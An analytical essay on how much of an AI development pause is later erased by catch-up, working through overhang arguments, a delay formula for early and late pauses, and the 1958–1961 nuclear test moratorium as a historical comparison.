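# How much of an AI pause is later erased: early halts, late halts and the jump on resumption

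## What a pause stops and what keeps growing

An AI pause is a halt to improving the most capable AI systems, for a set time or until some condition is met. Its advocates mostly want time to study existing systems and work out how to control stronger ones before anybody builds them.

A twelve-month pause may delay later AI systems by less than twelve months. While training is halted, factories may keep making chips, researchers may keep having ideas and investors may keep putting in money. Developers then restart with more to work with than they had when they stopped, and can make up part of the lost time. How much they make up depends on which activities halt, what happens to the others during the pause, and what share of AI research AI can already do when the pause begins.

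### How developers build a frontier system

Frontier systems are the most capable AI systems of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them in stages. Developers and data workers first gather and clean an enormous collection of text, images and other material. Developers then pre-train a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, on billions or trillions of examples. A training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with feedback that rewards good answers. This stage needs less computing but a great deal of human labour. Developers then combine the model with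 other software, release it and keep updating it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. A pause that banned only the largest pre-training runs would leave both methods available.

AI development depends on five inputs, which are compute, algorithms, data, staff and money. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation they deliver. Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn that calculation into a capable model. Money buys most of the other inputs, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

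Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that doubles its chips and finds a way to get the same result with half the computation has four times the effective compute it started with.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of what an agreement to pause would need, divides a laboratory's compute into three uses. Some runs existing models for paying customers (inference), some trains stronger models (capability research), and some goes to safety research, which aims to reduce the harm that models might do. All three use the same chips, so a pause can stop capability research while the laboratory keeps earning money and studying safety.

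### Where a halt can act

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists what a rule could restrict. The list includes how companies use their compute, the supply of compute, human researchers, and the use of AI systems in AI research.

The simplest halt on the list would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, so nobody could train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project sees two ways progress could continue anyway. Companies might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Serving customers can also produce data for later training. A company could have an outside firm produce and grade data and send it back, or it could train on the logs of its own customers' conversations. The group would have companies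 promise to do neither.

One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in 2023 that defends pausing, estimated that capping only the largest training runs, while all other research continued, would leave about 90 percent of the catch-up problem in place. The commenter thought that if all AI research stopped, only hardware would improve in any way that mattered, but that such a halt seemed unrealistic. One reason is that it would be hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart from outside.

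Halting chip production has little effect at first, because existing chips keep running. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model compute investment as also speeding up algorithmic progress. Epoch AI makes a similar point in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, noting that with less compute it may be harder to run the experiments needed to find better algorithms. If that is right, a halt to chip production also slows algorithmic progress, whereas a halt to training lets chips accumulate.

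A pause could also restrict the use of AI in AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Human researchers would continue working with these older models. The rule would cause little delay while AI contributes little to research, but a long delay once AI does most of it.

Stopping the release of new models, by contrast, hardly counts as a pause. As AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out, laboratories that learn from training rather than from deployment can keep learning how to make more powerful models without releasing any.

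### What builds up and what runs down

Overhang means inputs that build up during a pause and would allow a rapid rise in capability once it ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes the standard worry by imagining a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when the ban lifts, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise rapidly towards the old trend.

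Catch-up means that progress after a pause is faster than it would have been at the same capability level without the pause. An overhang makes catch-up possible but does not guarantee it. AI Impacts notes that an overhang does no harm if the restriction holds and nobody can evade it. It also notes that raising the ceiling gradually, or using safety audits instead of a ceiling, would avoid a sudden release. A pause with a fixed expiry date is dangerous unless somebody has decided what comes after it.

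Compute is the input most likely to grow through a halt. In Gan's model, installed compute keeps rising whatever a laboratory does, so a laboratory that pauses has more chips at every later level of capability than it would have had without the pause. Algorithms can also improve if the halt lets researchers experiment on smaller systems. Data accumulates as people use the models already on sale, and revenue from those users can pay for larger training runs later.

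These inputs multiply, so their combined growth can be very large. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined a three-year pause on large training runs. Three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times the compute per dollar. Algorithmic progress at the same rate would contribute another factor of 64, and doubling the largest budgets every year would contribute a factor of 8. The first run after the pause would then be about 32,000 times larger in effective compute. The chip figure rests on a comparison of two graphics cards, and the calculation assumes a new generation every year. More importantly, it assumes that every input grows as though there were no pause.

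The essay itself argues against that assumption. It lists the inputs as hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. The infrastructure ranges from software for large training runs to having enough very able people in one place. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of these inputs. Chip makers would spend less on research and build fewer factories, investors would fund less work, and fewer people would enter the field. Many steps also have to happen in order, so developers might need almost as long to complete the remaining steps after a pause as they would have needed without one.

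Progress in AI also drives further progress, as AI Impacts stresses, and a pause interrupts this process. New models bring in revenue, attract investment and talent, and keep researchers from quitting. A very large training run also goes better if the same people did one a tenth of the size the year before, and a laboratory that has paused for three years lacks that experience however many chips it owns.

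Critics in the essay's comments answered that chip makers sell to many customers besides the few laboratories training frontier models, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. One commenter thought that existing commitments would delay any cut in hardware research for a few years, and that a pause would discourage newcomers only if it lasted five years or more and people worldwide expected it to continue. These replies are stronger for short halts than for long ones. During a halt of six months or a year with a known end date, most chips on order will arrive and most staff will stay. An open-ended halt of a decade gives investors little reason to wait. Epoch AI adds that lead times lengthen as laboratories build larger data centres, so those not started during a long pause would take a long time to build afterwards.

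### Early and late pauses

Research labor is another input to AI progress. People have done most AI research so far, and their number grows slowly. Once AI systems can do the research, chips can replace human staff, so a stockpile of chips also adds to the supply of research labor. An early pause begins before AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, and a late pause begins once they can.

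Writing software is a large part of AI research, and the AI Futures Project uses a milestone close to the dividing line, called the Automated Coder. At this milestone, AI fully automates software engineering, and companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running and interpreting the results, so it may not be fully automated as soon as coding is.

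Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic still found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. *The work now within reach* reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour in mid-August. People there still set the priorities and judge the results, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such counts suggest.

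Whether that makes a pause in late 2026 early or late depends on what counts as AI doing the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a self-reported index that Anthropic built from its internal records. In August, Claude did at least large portions of the task under close human direction in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. It led 26 percent, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, and it worked with full autonomy in none. The 26 percent is the better guide, because a system that needs close direction cannot carry research forward much faster than the people directing it can keep up, and a pause is early while that limit holds. On this reading, a pause beginning in late 2026 would still be early, though the share Claude led had risen from under 1 percent in February.

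### Two ways to measure the result

The question of whether a pause "worked" combines two separate quantities, the share erased and the resumption speed. The share erased is the percentage of the pause's length that developers have made up by the time they reach a stated later milestone. At 0 percent, the full delay remains. Resumption speed is the pace of progress just after restart divided by the pace just before the halt, so a value of 2 means progress is twice as fast as before.

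The two can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, two pauses each last twelve months. Progress would have run at a steady pace without them, and it resumes at a faster steady pace afterward. The early pause begins when the milestone is 40 months away, and the late pause begins when it is 6 months away.

| | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|
| Months to the milestone without a pause | 40 | 6 |
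| Resumption speed | 1.25 | 3 |
| Months from restart to the milestone | 32 | 2 |
| Months made up | 8 | 4 |
| Share erased | 67% | 33% |
| Delay remaining, in months | 4 | 8 |

A modest speedup after the early pause erases two thirds of the delay because it continues for years. Progress triples after the late pause, but this erases only a third of the twelve-month delay because just six months of work remained. Even finishing that work instantly would have recovered only six months.

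The choice of milestone matters just as much, so a figure for the share erased means little unless the milestone is stated. Had the early pause's milestone been 10 months away instead of 40, developers would have made up only 2 months by the time they reached it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds the same pattern in a model where compute grows during the halt. The capability just above the frozen level is delayed by the full length of the pause, and the final milestone by less.

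The remaining delay gives researchers and governments time to prepare. In Gan's model, safety research done during a halt also protects every stronger AI system that follows, and governments can use the same months to write rules and train inspectors. Rapid progress after the restart reduces this benefit, because developers have less time at each new level of capability to find and correct faults before the next model arrives. AI Impacts considers it bad to move quickly through the levels just below very dangerous systems, where time is most valuable because researchers have stronger models to study and work with. Gan assumes that the danger depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, but acknowledges that catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

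*Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives reasons to doubt that this cost is usually large. A pause reduces the time with powerful models only if developers then use up the stockpile faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause, and people who expect the last stretch to be short have little time there to lose. The late pause in the table meets that condition. It delays the milestone by eight months but cuts the time for observing increasingly strong systems from six months to two.

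## Three models of how much delay remains

How much of a pause's delay remains depends on what drives capability progress. If capability advances only through work that the halt stops, developers restart where they left off and the full delay remains. If it depends only on chips, money and ideas that keep arriving on schedule during the halt, developers can return to the old trend almost at once. A third model, which counts accumulated research, covers the cases in between and gives the delay in months for any milestone.

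### The two limits

In the stopped-clock model, a pause freezes everything that matters for progress. A twelve-month pause delays every later milestone by twelve months, so the share erased is 0 percent. After the pause, the laboratory passes each level of capability at the same pace as it would have without one, so the resumption speed is 1. Gan uses this case as a benchmark. It is exact only if inputs stay constant during the pause or their growth doesn't speed up later progress.

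In the return-to-trend model, the date determines how capable the best systems can be. A milestone due after the pause ends arrives on time, so 100 percent of the delay is erased. A milestone due during the pause arrives on the day of the restart, so with a twelve-month pause, one due in month 4 is eight months late. Capability jumps on restart to where the trend would have put it, so the resumption speed is infinite.

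If the return-to-trend model were right, a pause would delay only what would otherwise have happened before it ended. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* agrees that a pause clearly gains time if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in that period, and that the less likely this is, the less the pause can gain. But the essay argues that a pause would probably gain some time in other cases too, because capabilities are unlikely to catch up quickly and fully.

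AI Impacts describes the same two limits in *Cruxes for overhang*, using two simplified models. One is the return-to-trend model, in which progress follows an underlying curve and laboratories catch up to it when they restart. The other is the stopped-clock model, in which progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length t sets capability back by t. A graph in the post shows one path without a pause and three with one, which end up close to the original path, well below it, or in between. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in the middle but does not know where.

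Under the return-to-trend model, a leading laboratory that pauses alone gets its lead back when it restarts, while under the stopped-clock model it loses a month of lead for every month it waits.

AI Impacts suggests a thought experiment to help judge how much delay would remain. It asks how much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute explains most of the progress since then, and a laboratory with a stockpile of chips could make up most of the time lost to a pause at once. If it would have been much weaker, methods and experience explain much of the progress, and a pause that stops people from gaining them causes a longer delay. Nobody can run the experiment, and AI Impacts doubts that history offers a close analogue, which would be a technology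 with an input like training compute that rose steadily until some outside event stopped it.

A footnote in the post describes a second pair of simplified models, which concern spending. In the first, developers can efficiently turn large sums into training compute, and capability depends only on training compute. In the second, extra spending adds almost nothing once a training run is much larger than any before it. AI Impacts again expects the truth to lie in between. A paused industry with plenty of money could recover quickly under the first model, but not under the second, because developers would have to scale up through successive sizes of training run.

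### Counting accumulated research

Both limits leave out how much research developers have actually done. Gan's progress law includes it. In the law, the pace of progress is the product of two factors:

pace of progress = φ(F) × research capacity

F is the current level of capability, and φ(F) is research productivity at that level. In Gan's scenario, φ(F) rises with F because better models help with AI research. Research capacity is the compute devoted to capability research, raised to a power that allows for diminishing returns. Gan sets the power at one half, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. Compute in the scenario doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, so research capacity doubles every year.

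Dividing both sides by φ(F) shows that each small gain in capability uses an amount of research capacity that depends on the level of capability, not on the date. Adding up these amounts from the level where the pause begins to the milestone gives a fixed total of research that developers must do.

Measure time in years from the start of the pause, and set research capacity at that moment to 1. Capacity then grows as exp(gt), where g is its growth rate and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Without a pause, developers reach the milestone after m years, having accumulated

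(1/g) [exp(gm) − 1]

With a pause of d years, they accumulate nothing before date d. They reach the milestone at some later date T, having accumulated

(1/g) [exp(gT) − exp(gd)]

The milestone takes the same total in both cases, so the two expressions are equal:

exp(gT) = exp(gm) + exp(gd) − 1

Taking logarithms and subtracting m gives the delay:

T − m = (1/g) ln[1 + exp(−gm)(exp(gd) − 1)]

The term exp(gd) − 1 is proportional to the research that developers missed during the pause. The term exp(−gm) scales that loss down according to the capacity they have by the time the milestone is due. The missed research is a fixed amount of work, so developers with more capacity can do it in less time.

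The formula does not include research productivity, φ(F). AI that speeds up AI research brings a milestone closer and so reduces m. But if two milestones have the same m and capacity grows at the same rate, the delay is the same whether AI or people do most of the research.

If capacity doubles every year, including during a twelve-month pause, a milestone six months away when the pause begins arrives 9.3 months late. Developers restart with twice the capacity, so they finish the remaining six months of work in about 3.3 months and make up 2.7 months of the twelve. A milestone 60 months away arrives only about half a month late. These figures are new calculations from the formula, which also reproduces the one comparable figure in Gan's paper, a delay of 5.2 months for a milestone 18 months away.

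Both limiting models are special cases of this one. As the growth rate g falls towards zero, the delay approaches the full length of the pause, because developers who restart with the capacity they had before cannot catch up. As g becomes very large, the larger of exp(gm) and exp(gd) far exceeds the other terms in the equation for exp(gT). The milestone then arrives on its original date or on the day of the restart, whichever is later, as in the return-to-trend model.

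The remaining delay therefore depends heavily on how fast capacity grows. If capacity doubled every two years instead of every year, a twelve-month pause would delay the milestone six months ahead by 10.3 months and the milestone 60 months ahead by 2.4 months. If it doubled every six months, the delays would be 7.9 months and less than a day, respectively.

### Slower growth during the pause

Gan's calculation keeps research capacity growing at its full rate throughout the pause. A halt that also reduced chip orders or hiring would slow it. Suppose capacity grows at a lower rate g′ during the pause and returns to the rate g afterwards. At the restart it stands at exp(g′d) instead of exp(gd), and the same steps as before give

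delay = d(1 − g′/g) + (1/g) ln[1 + exp(−gm)(exp(g′d) − 1)]

The second part of the delay shrinks towards zero as the milestone gets further away, but the first part remains. A laboratory whose capacity fell behind its old trend during the pause never catches up, because its capacity afterwards grows only at the old rate. If capacity grows at half its usual rate during a twelve-month pause, it ends up permanently six months behind its trend.

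In the long run, then, the share erased equals g′/g, the share of normal input growth that continued through the pause. Developers eventually erase nearly the whole pause if all growth continued, and none of it if growth stopped, as in the stopped-clock model.

| Months to the milestone when the pause begins | Delay with full growth, in months | Share erased | Delay with half growth, in months | Share erased |
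|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.3 | 23% | 10.4 | 13% |
| 12 | 7.0 | 42% | 9.3 | 23% |
| 24 | 3.9 | 68% | 7.7 | 36% |
| 36 | 2.0 | 83% | 6.9 | 43% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 96% | 6.2 | 48% |

The table gives calculations for a twelve-month pause, with capacity normally doubling every year. Changes in input growth during the pause make little difference to a milestone six months ahead, but they can change the delay to a milestone five years ahead from half a month to half a year. How much an early pause delays distant milestones, such as AI that outperforms human experts, therefore depends heavily on whether it also slows chips and investment. Most of the delay from a late pause remains either way, because the pause begins close to those milestones.

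Whitfill and colleagues reach the same long-run limit by a different route. They study the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete at a given reliability. In their data, which run from 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and the compute used for research and training grew at roughly constant rates. They derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. If compute grew at half its usual rate for twelve months and then returned to its normal growth rate, it would be six months behind its trend, and so would the time horizon. This result only partly supports the limit, because the derivation assumes that compute is the bottleneck and rules out AI systems that speed up progress just by supplying more research labor. It therefore fits an early pause better than a late one.

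### The pace after the restart

In the same model, progress at the restart is exp(g′d) times as fast as just before the halt, because capacity has changed but capability and research productivity have not. After a twelve-month pause, this resumption speed is 2 if capacity doubles yearly during the pause, 1.4 if it grows at half that rate, and 1 if it doesn't grow.

The jump in pace does not depend on how far away the milestone is. A twelve-month pause doubles the pace on resumption whether the milestone was six months ahead or sixty, although developers erase 23 percent of the pause by the nearer milestone and 96 percent by the farther one. The accumulated-inputs model alone is therefore no reason to expect a larger jump after a late pause. The jump would be larger only if capacity grew faster late on, for instance because chips had begun to do researchers' work, or if returns to extra compute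 diminished less.

Catch-up also fades. Immediately after the restart, progress is twice as fast as it would have been at the same capability level without the pause. It is 1.5 times as fast at the level originally due 12 months after the pause began, and only 3 percent faster at the level due after 60 months.

A longer pause makes progress resume much faster but adds little delay to distant milestones. If the pause lasts 24 months and capacity keeps doubling every year, progress restarts four times as fast. A milestone 60 months ahead then arrives about 1.6 months late, compared with half a month late after a 12-month pause. The second year of pausing therefore adds about one month of delay at that milestone while doubling the jump in pace. It has a larger effect on a milestone six months ahead, where the delay rises from 9.3 months to 19.7.

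A regulator could also prevent the catch-up by limiting the share of compute that a laboratory uses for capability research. Gan shows that a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its old path exactly while using a smaller share. In the scenario, that share falls from one half to one eighth, because total compute has quadrupled. The laboratory can use the remaining chips to serve customers or do safety research. With this limit after the restart, the share erased is 0 percent and the resumption speed is 1, even though chips accumulated throughout the pause. The regulator would have to tighten the limit in line with compute growth during the pause and keep it in place until the milestone.

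### Where the assumptions can fail

The least secure assumption, which Gan lists among the limits of the analysis, is that inputs grow regardless of the pause. That growth could slow if demand falls, as *Against "argument from overhang risk"* expects, or if the feedback that AI Impacts describes is lost. It could also accelerate. Gan notes that a laboratory with a limit on its research share might invest more to restore its speed. If a pause led companies to buy chips faster than they otherwise would have, g′ would exceed g and distant milestones could arrive earlier than with no pause.

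Growth may also fail to recover after the restart. Epoch AI describes companies reassessing their investment once they see returns from earlier spending, and a pause could postpone those returns. It also estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and putting it to use. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as current trends imply.

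A lasting slowdown would delay milestones far more than the pause. If capacity growth halved when the pause began and never recovered, the milestone 60 months ahead would arrive about 38 months late, more than three times the length of the pause. Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern without a pause, using OpenAI's projections that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years. A lasting slowdown delays distant milestones the most, the reverse of a temporary halt with full input growth. A permanent halving is an extreme case, and nothing in these sources suggests that a twelve-month pause would cause one. But even a small lasting loss of growth would cause more delay than the half month in the table.

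The formula also treats the halt as complete. If a rule stops large training runs but lets researchers keep working on smaller systems, they do part of the research they need during the pause. Suppose research continues at half its normal capacity and developers can apply all of the results on restart. They then reach the milestone 24 months ahead about 2 months late instead of 3.9. They finish the research for the milestone six months ahead before the pause ends, so they reach it on the day of the restart, six months late instead of 9.3. A partial halt therefore loses delay at near milestones too, where a complete halt keeps most of it.

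Some inputs to AI progress may not behave like accumulated research. A training run uses the chips available at the time, so capability could jump when training resumes, whereas the formula has it rise smoothly from the level where it stopped. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithms and training compute separately. Their equation for algorithms has the same form as Gan's progress law, so each level of algorithmic efficiency takes a fixed total of experimental work, while training compute enters at its current level. If their equations hold for a halt, a laboratory whose chips kept accumulating would recover the progress that comes from training compute with its first full-sized run, and the progress that comes from algorithms over the following months or years. The first model after a pause could then be much stronger than the last one before it, and near milestones would be less delayed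 than the table suggests.

It is uncertain whether a much larger run would bring such large gains. Whitfill and colleagues tested how the time horizon rises with training compute in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. A single slope fitted the results fairly well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. This may be because Meta trained the larger Llama models on the same amount of data as the smaller ones, and the fit improved when the researchers adjusted for this. They do not consider the evidence decisive, and it does not cover runs far larger than any done so far, which matter most after a long pause.

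Steps that must happen in order also take a minimum amount of time, however many chips a laboratory has. Under the formula with full input growth, developers would need about 16 months after the restart to reach the milestone that was 24 months away. If the remaining steps took at least 20 months, the milestone would be 8 months late instead of 3.9, and the share erased would fall from 68 to 33 percent. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that developers are unlikely to be able to use up any sizeable overhang within months. It cites the 2023 shortage of AI chips as strong evidence that a pause would not remove all or nearly all of the obstacles at once. But that shortage occurred while developers were training freely. After a pause in training alone, chips might be the one plentiful input, so other obstacles are better grounds for expecting a slow catch-up.

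Different inputs also take different amounts of time to put to use. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an online essay, separately tracks the size and delay of three overhangs: unspent money, unexploited hardware improvements and undiscovered software improvements. Building a new supercomputer, for example, takes about 15 months, though the calculation uses 10. The model covers the period when AI can do most cognitive work and progress becomes explosive, which it assumes begins at a fixed level of capability. Developers who reach that level with less efficient software must have compensated with more money or better hardware. They therefore enter the period with more software improvements still to find and more computing power for AI researchers to find them with.

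The essay concludes that a pause which mainly slows software research could make later progress faster. Its simulations test a related case, in which developers use up the investment overhang three times as fast before the explosive period. The maximum speed of progress then rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten in effective compute per year. Without the assumption that larger training clusters can run more AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Several parameters are arbitrary, and the essay warns that the numbers are illustrative, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect. A commenter also objected that the investment overhang doubles every couple of years as spending on AI chip production grows, rather than staying fixed. Even without these numbers, two pauses that prevent the same total amount of research could lead to different speeds afterwards, depending on which inputs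 kept growing.

Finally, the formula assumes that developers can use every accumulated chip on the first day. Suppose instead that they work at their old capacity for the first six months after the restart, while they install the new chips and adapt their software, before reaching full capacity. The milestone 60 months ahead then arrives 0.8 months late instead of 0.5. The milestone six months ahead arrives 12.4 months late instead of 9.3, slightly more than the length of the pause, because without the pause developers' capacity would have grown as they approached it. How quickly developers can start using the accumulated chips therefore matters little for distant milestones, but after a late pause it could determine whether they make up any time before the milestone.

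## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

How quickly a programme recovers after a halt depends partly on what its staff did during it. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 allows a rare comparison, because the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing at about the same time and resumed within two weeks of each other. The Soviet Union had a large series of tests ready, but the United States did not and took almost eight months to return to testing in the atmosphere.

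### A halt without a treaty

The United States stopped testing on 31 October 1958. The U.S. Department of Energy's official catalogue, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), describes this as a unilateral moratorium, which President Dwight Eisenhower announced on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an outline of diplomatic records from the Kennedy years, describes it as a joint moratorium of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Both descriptions fit, because the three governments stopped in parallel while their diplomats in Geneva tried and failed to agree on a permanent ban.

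The Western powers and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about inspection. The Australian prime minister, Menzies, reported in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that in March 1961 the Western powers offered to cut on-site inspections in each nuclear country from a fixed twenty to possibly twelve. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying. So the halt went ahead without inspectors. It also had no treaty, unlike the naval limits of the 1920s, and so no agreed rule on how far either side could prepare to resume testing. By the summer of 1961, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. The halt also did not bind France, which exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and two more that year.

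Weapons establishments pushed hard for new tests from the beginning, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011). Historians at the National Security Archive (2003), a research institute in Washington, describe pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of low-yield battlefield weapons. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the halt was delaying weapons development.

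The Soviet Union resumed testing first. Its news agency announced the decision on 30 August 1961, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Kennedy ordered underground testing on 5 September, after three Soviet tests, and the United States carried out its first test since the moratorium on 15 September.

### How far testing speeded up

The test counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The Soviet yields (the energy released) are estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. The American yields come from *United States Nuclear Tests* by Norris and Cochran (1994), who often had only broad official ranges and assigned an average to each. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

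| Year | Soviet tests | Soviet yield, megatons | American tests | American yield, megatons | British tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 16 | 6.2 | 32 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 1958 | 34 | 16.2 | 77 | 35.6 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 86.4 | 10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1962 | 79 | 133.8 | 96 | 24.1 | 2 |
| 1963 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 0.6 | 0 |

The U.S. Department of Energy now lists four of the 47 American tests in 1963 as joint tests with Britain.

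All 59 Soviet tests of 1961 took place in the last four months of the year. On 30 October, a bomber dropped a device over Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, and it exploded at an altitude of four kilometres with a yield of about 50 megatons. The largest American test ever, in 1954, yielded 15 megatons. The Soviet bomb's makers had set it to only about a third of its full yield, and the Soviet Union never deployed it. It still released more than half the total energy of that year's Soviet tests.

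The ten American tests of autumn 1961 had an estimated combined yield of 56 kilotons, about 1/900 of that one bomb's yield. The United States returned to large explosions in the Pacific with Operation Dominic, which ran from 25 April to early November 1962 and included high-altitude tests for the Defense Department. Meanwhile, underground testing continued in Nevada.

The table below compares testing after the restart with testing in 1957, the last full year before the halt, and in 1958, treated as ten months of testing. It converts part-years to annual rates.

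| Resumption speed, by number of tests | Soviet Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 1961, against 1957 | 11 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1962, against 1957 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Rest of 1961, against 1958 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1962, against 1958 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The size of the jump after the moratorium depends on the baseline, because both superpowers hurried to finish tests before the halt. American testing more than doubled between 1957 and 1958. After the moratorium it ran at three times the 1957 rate, which only matched the pace of the ten months before the halt. An expected pause may speed up work beforehand, so a comparison with the final months before it understates how much the restart exceeded normal activity.

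Comparisons of yield depend even more on the baseline year. American tests released 70 times as much energy in 1962 as in 1957, but a third less than in 1958. Most of the difference between 1957 and 1958 arises because the United States had been exploding its largest bombs in the Pacific in alternate years, and 1957 was a year of smaller tests in Nevada.

### Prepared and unprepared restarts

The moratorium stopped nuclear explosions but not most of the work that comes before them. Designers on both sides could keep designing weapons and calculating how they would behave, using computers that improved during the halt. For example, the staff of Plowshare, an American programme for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, made many plans and ran experiments with conventional explosives during the moratorium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. They set off their first nuclear device on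 10 December 1961, less than three months after American testing resumed.

The Soviet Union appears to have prepared a whole series of tests before announcing that it would resume. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* reports that Kennedy, announcing the first American test, complained that the Soviets had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". He had an obvious interest in blaming Moscow, but the pace of the Soviet tests supports him. Three explosions in the first five days and 59 in four months would have needed devices, aircraft, instruments and crews in place before the announcement.

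American preparation started later and covered less. A list of White House papers in the U.S. State Department's *August 1961* includes Kennedy's approval, on 7 August, of laboratory experiments with yields of up to one ton. The next day, just over three weeks before the Soviet restart, his national security adviser asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, for a standby plan to resume testing. That request probably helps explain how the United States could test underground only ten days after Kennedy gave the order.

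Atmospheric testing was harder to revive because it needed ships, aircraft, instruments and a remote site, and the United States had not kept all of these ready. On 16 August 1961, sixteen days before the Soviet restart, the Air Force disbanded the group that had supported its atmospheric tests. Staff are also hard to keep ready. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported that Kennedy rejected another uninspected moratorium partly because nobody could expect scientists to keep preparing tests that might never happen.

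Lost readiness accounts for only part of the eight-month gap. Kennedy's advisers spent the winter arguing over whether to test in the atmosphere. Kennedy wanted to avoid such tests on American soil and asked to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first wanted to know what the tests were for, then asked that any announcement be tied to a new disarmament offer. Kennedy announced on 2 March 1962 that preparations would begin, and the first explosion came less than eight weeks later. Unless much of the preparation had quietly started earlier, deliberation took longer than rebuilding.

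In 1963, after a treaty banned atmospheric tests, the United States began funding a programme to stay ready to resume them. Its slow restart after the moratorium had shown that readiness declines during a halt unless someone maintains it.

Britain went through the same halt as the superpowers but hardly resumed testing afterwards, at less than a third of its 1957 rate. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, uses archives to argue that the government was very reluctant to test and that neither the armed forces nor atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. Britain had also arranged to test underground in Nevada in return for lending the United States Christmas Island. Designs accumulated during a halt make a surge possible, but only if there is also a desire to test them.

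### Whether the surge recovered lost time

The Soviet Union eventually made up the full number of tests it missed during the moratorium. Had it continued at its 1957 pace from January 1959, it would have carried out 48 tests by the end of 1961, but it actually carried out 59. At its faster 1958 pace, it would have carried out 136 by the end of 1962, and it actually carried out 138. The United States did not reach the total implied by its 1957 pace until 1964, and it never reached the total implied by its 1958 pace.

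Even with the surge in testing after the halt, weapons may still have arrived later than they would have without it. Designers explode a device, study the results and use them to plan the next one. A surge can clear a queue of finished designs within months, but tests every two days leave little time to learn from each result. Kennedy made a similar point in his March 1962 address, according to a transcript from the film archive Footage Farm. He told Americans that the autumn tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority, but had given Soviet laboratories data for two or three years of analysis and experiment, which would lead to another test series. On that timetable, the number of tests recovered well before the weapons work did.

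The Joint Chiefs' complaint supports the view that the halt caused a real delay, though they wanted to resume testing and had reason to stress the harm from waiting. A panel of technical experts convened by Kennedy's disarmament adviser also found that a test ban could hinder weapons development, and held that this risk had to be weighed against the country's other risks. Both assessments predate the restart, so neither can show how much of the delay the later tests removed.

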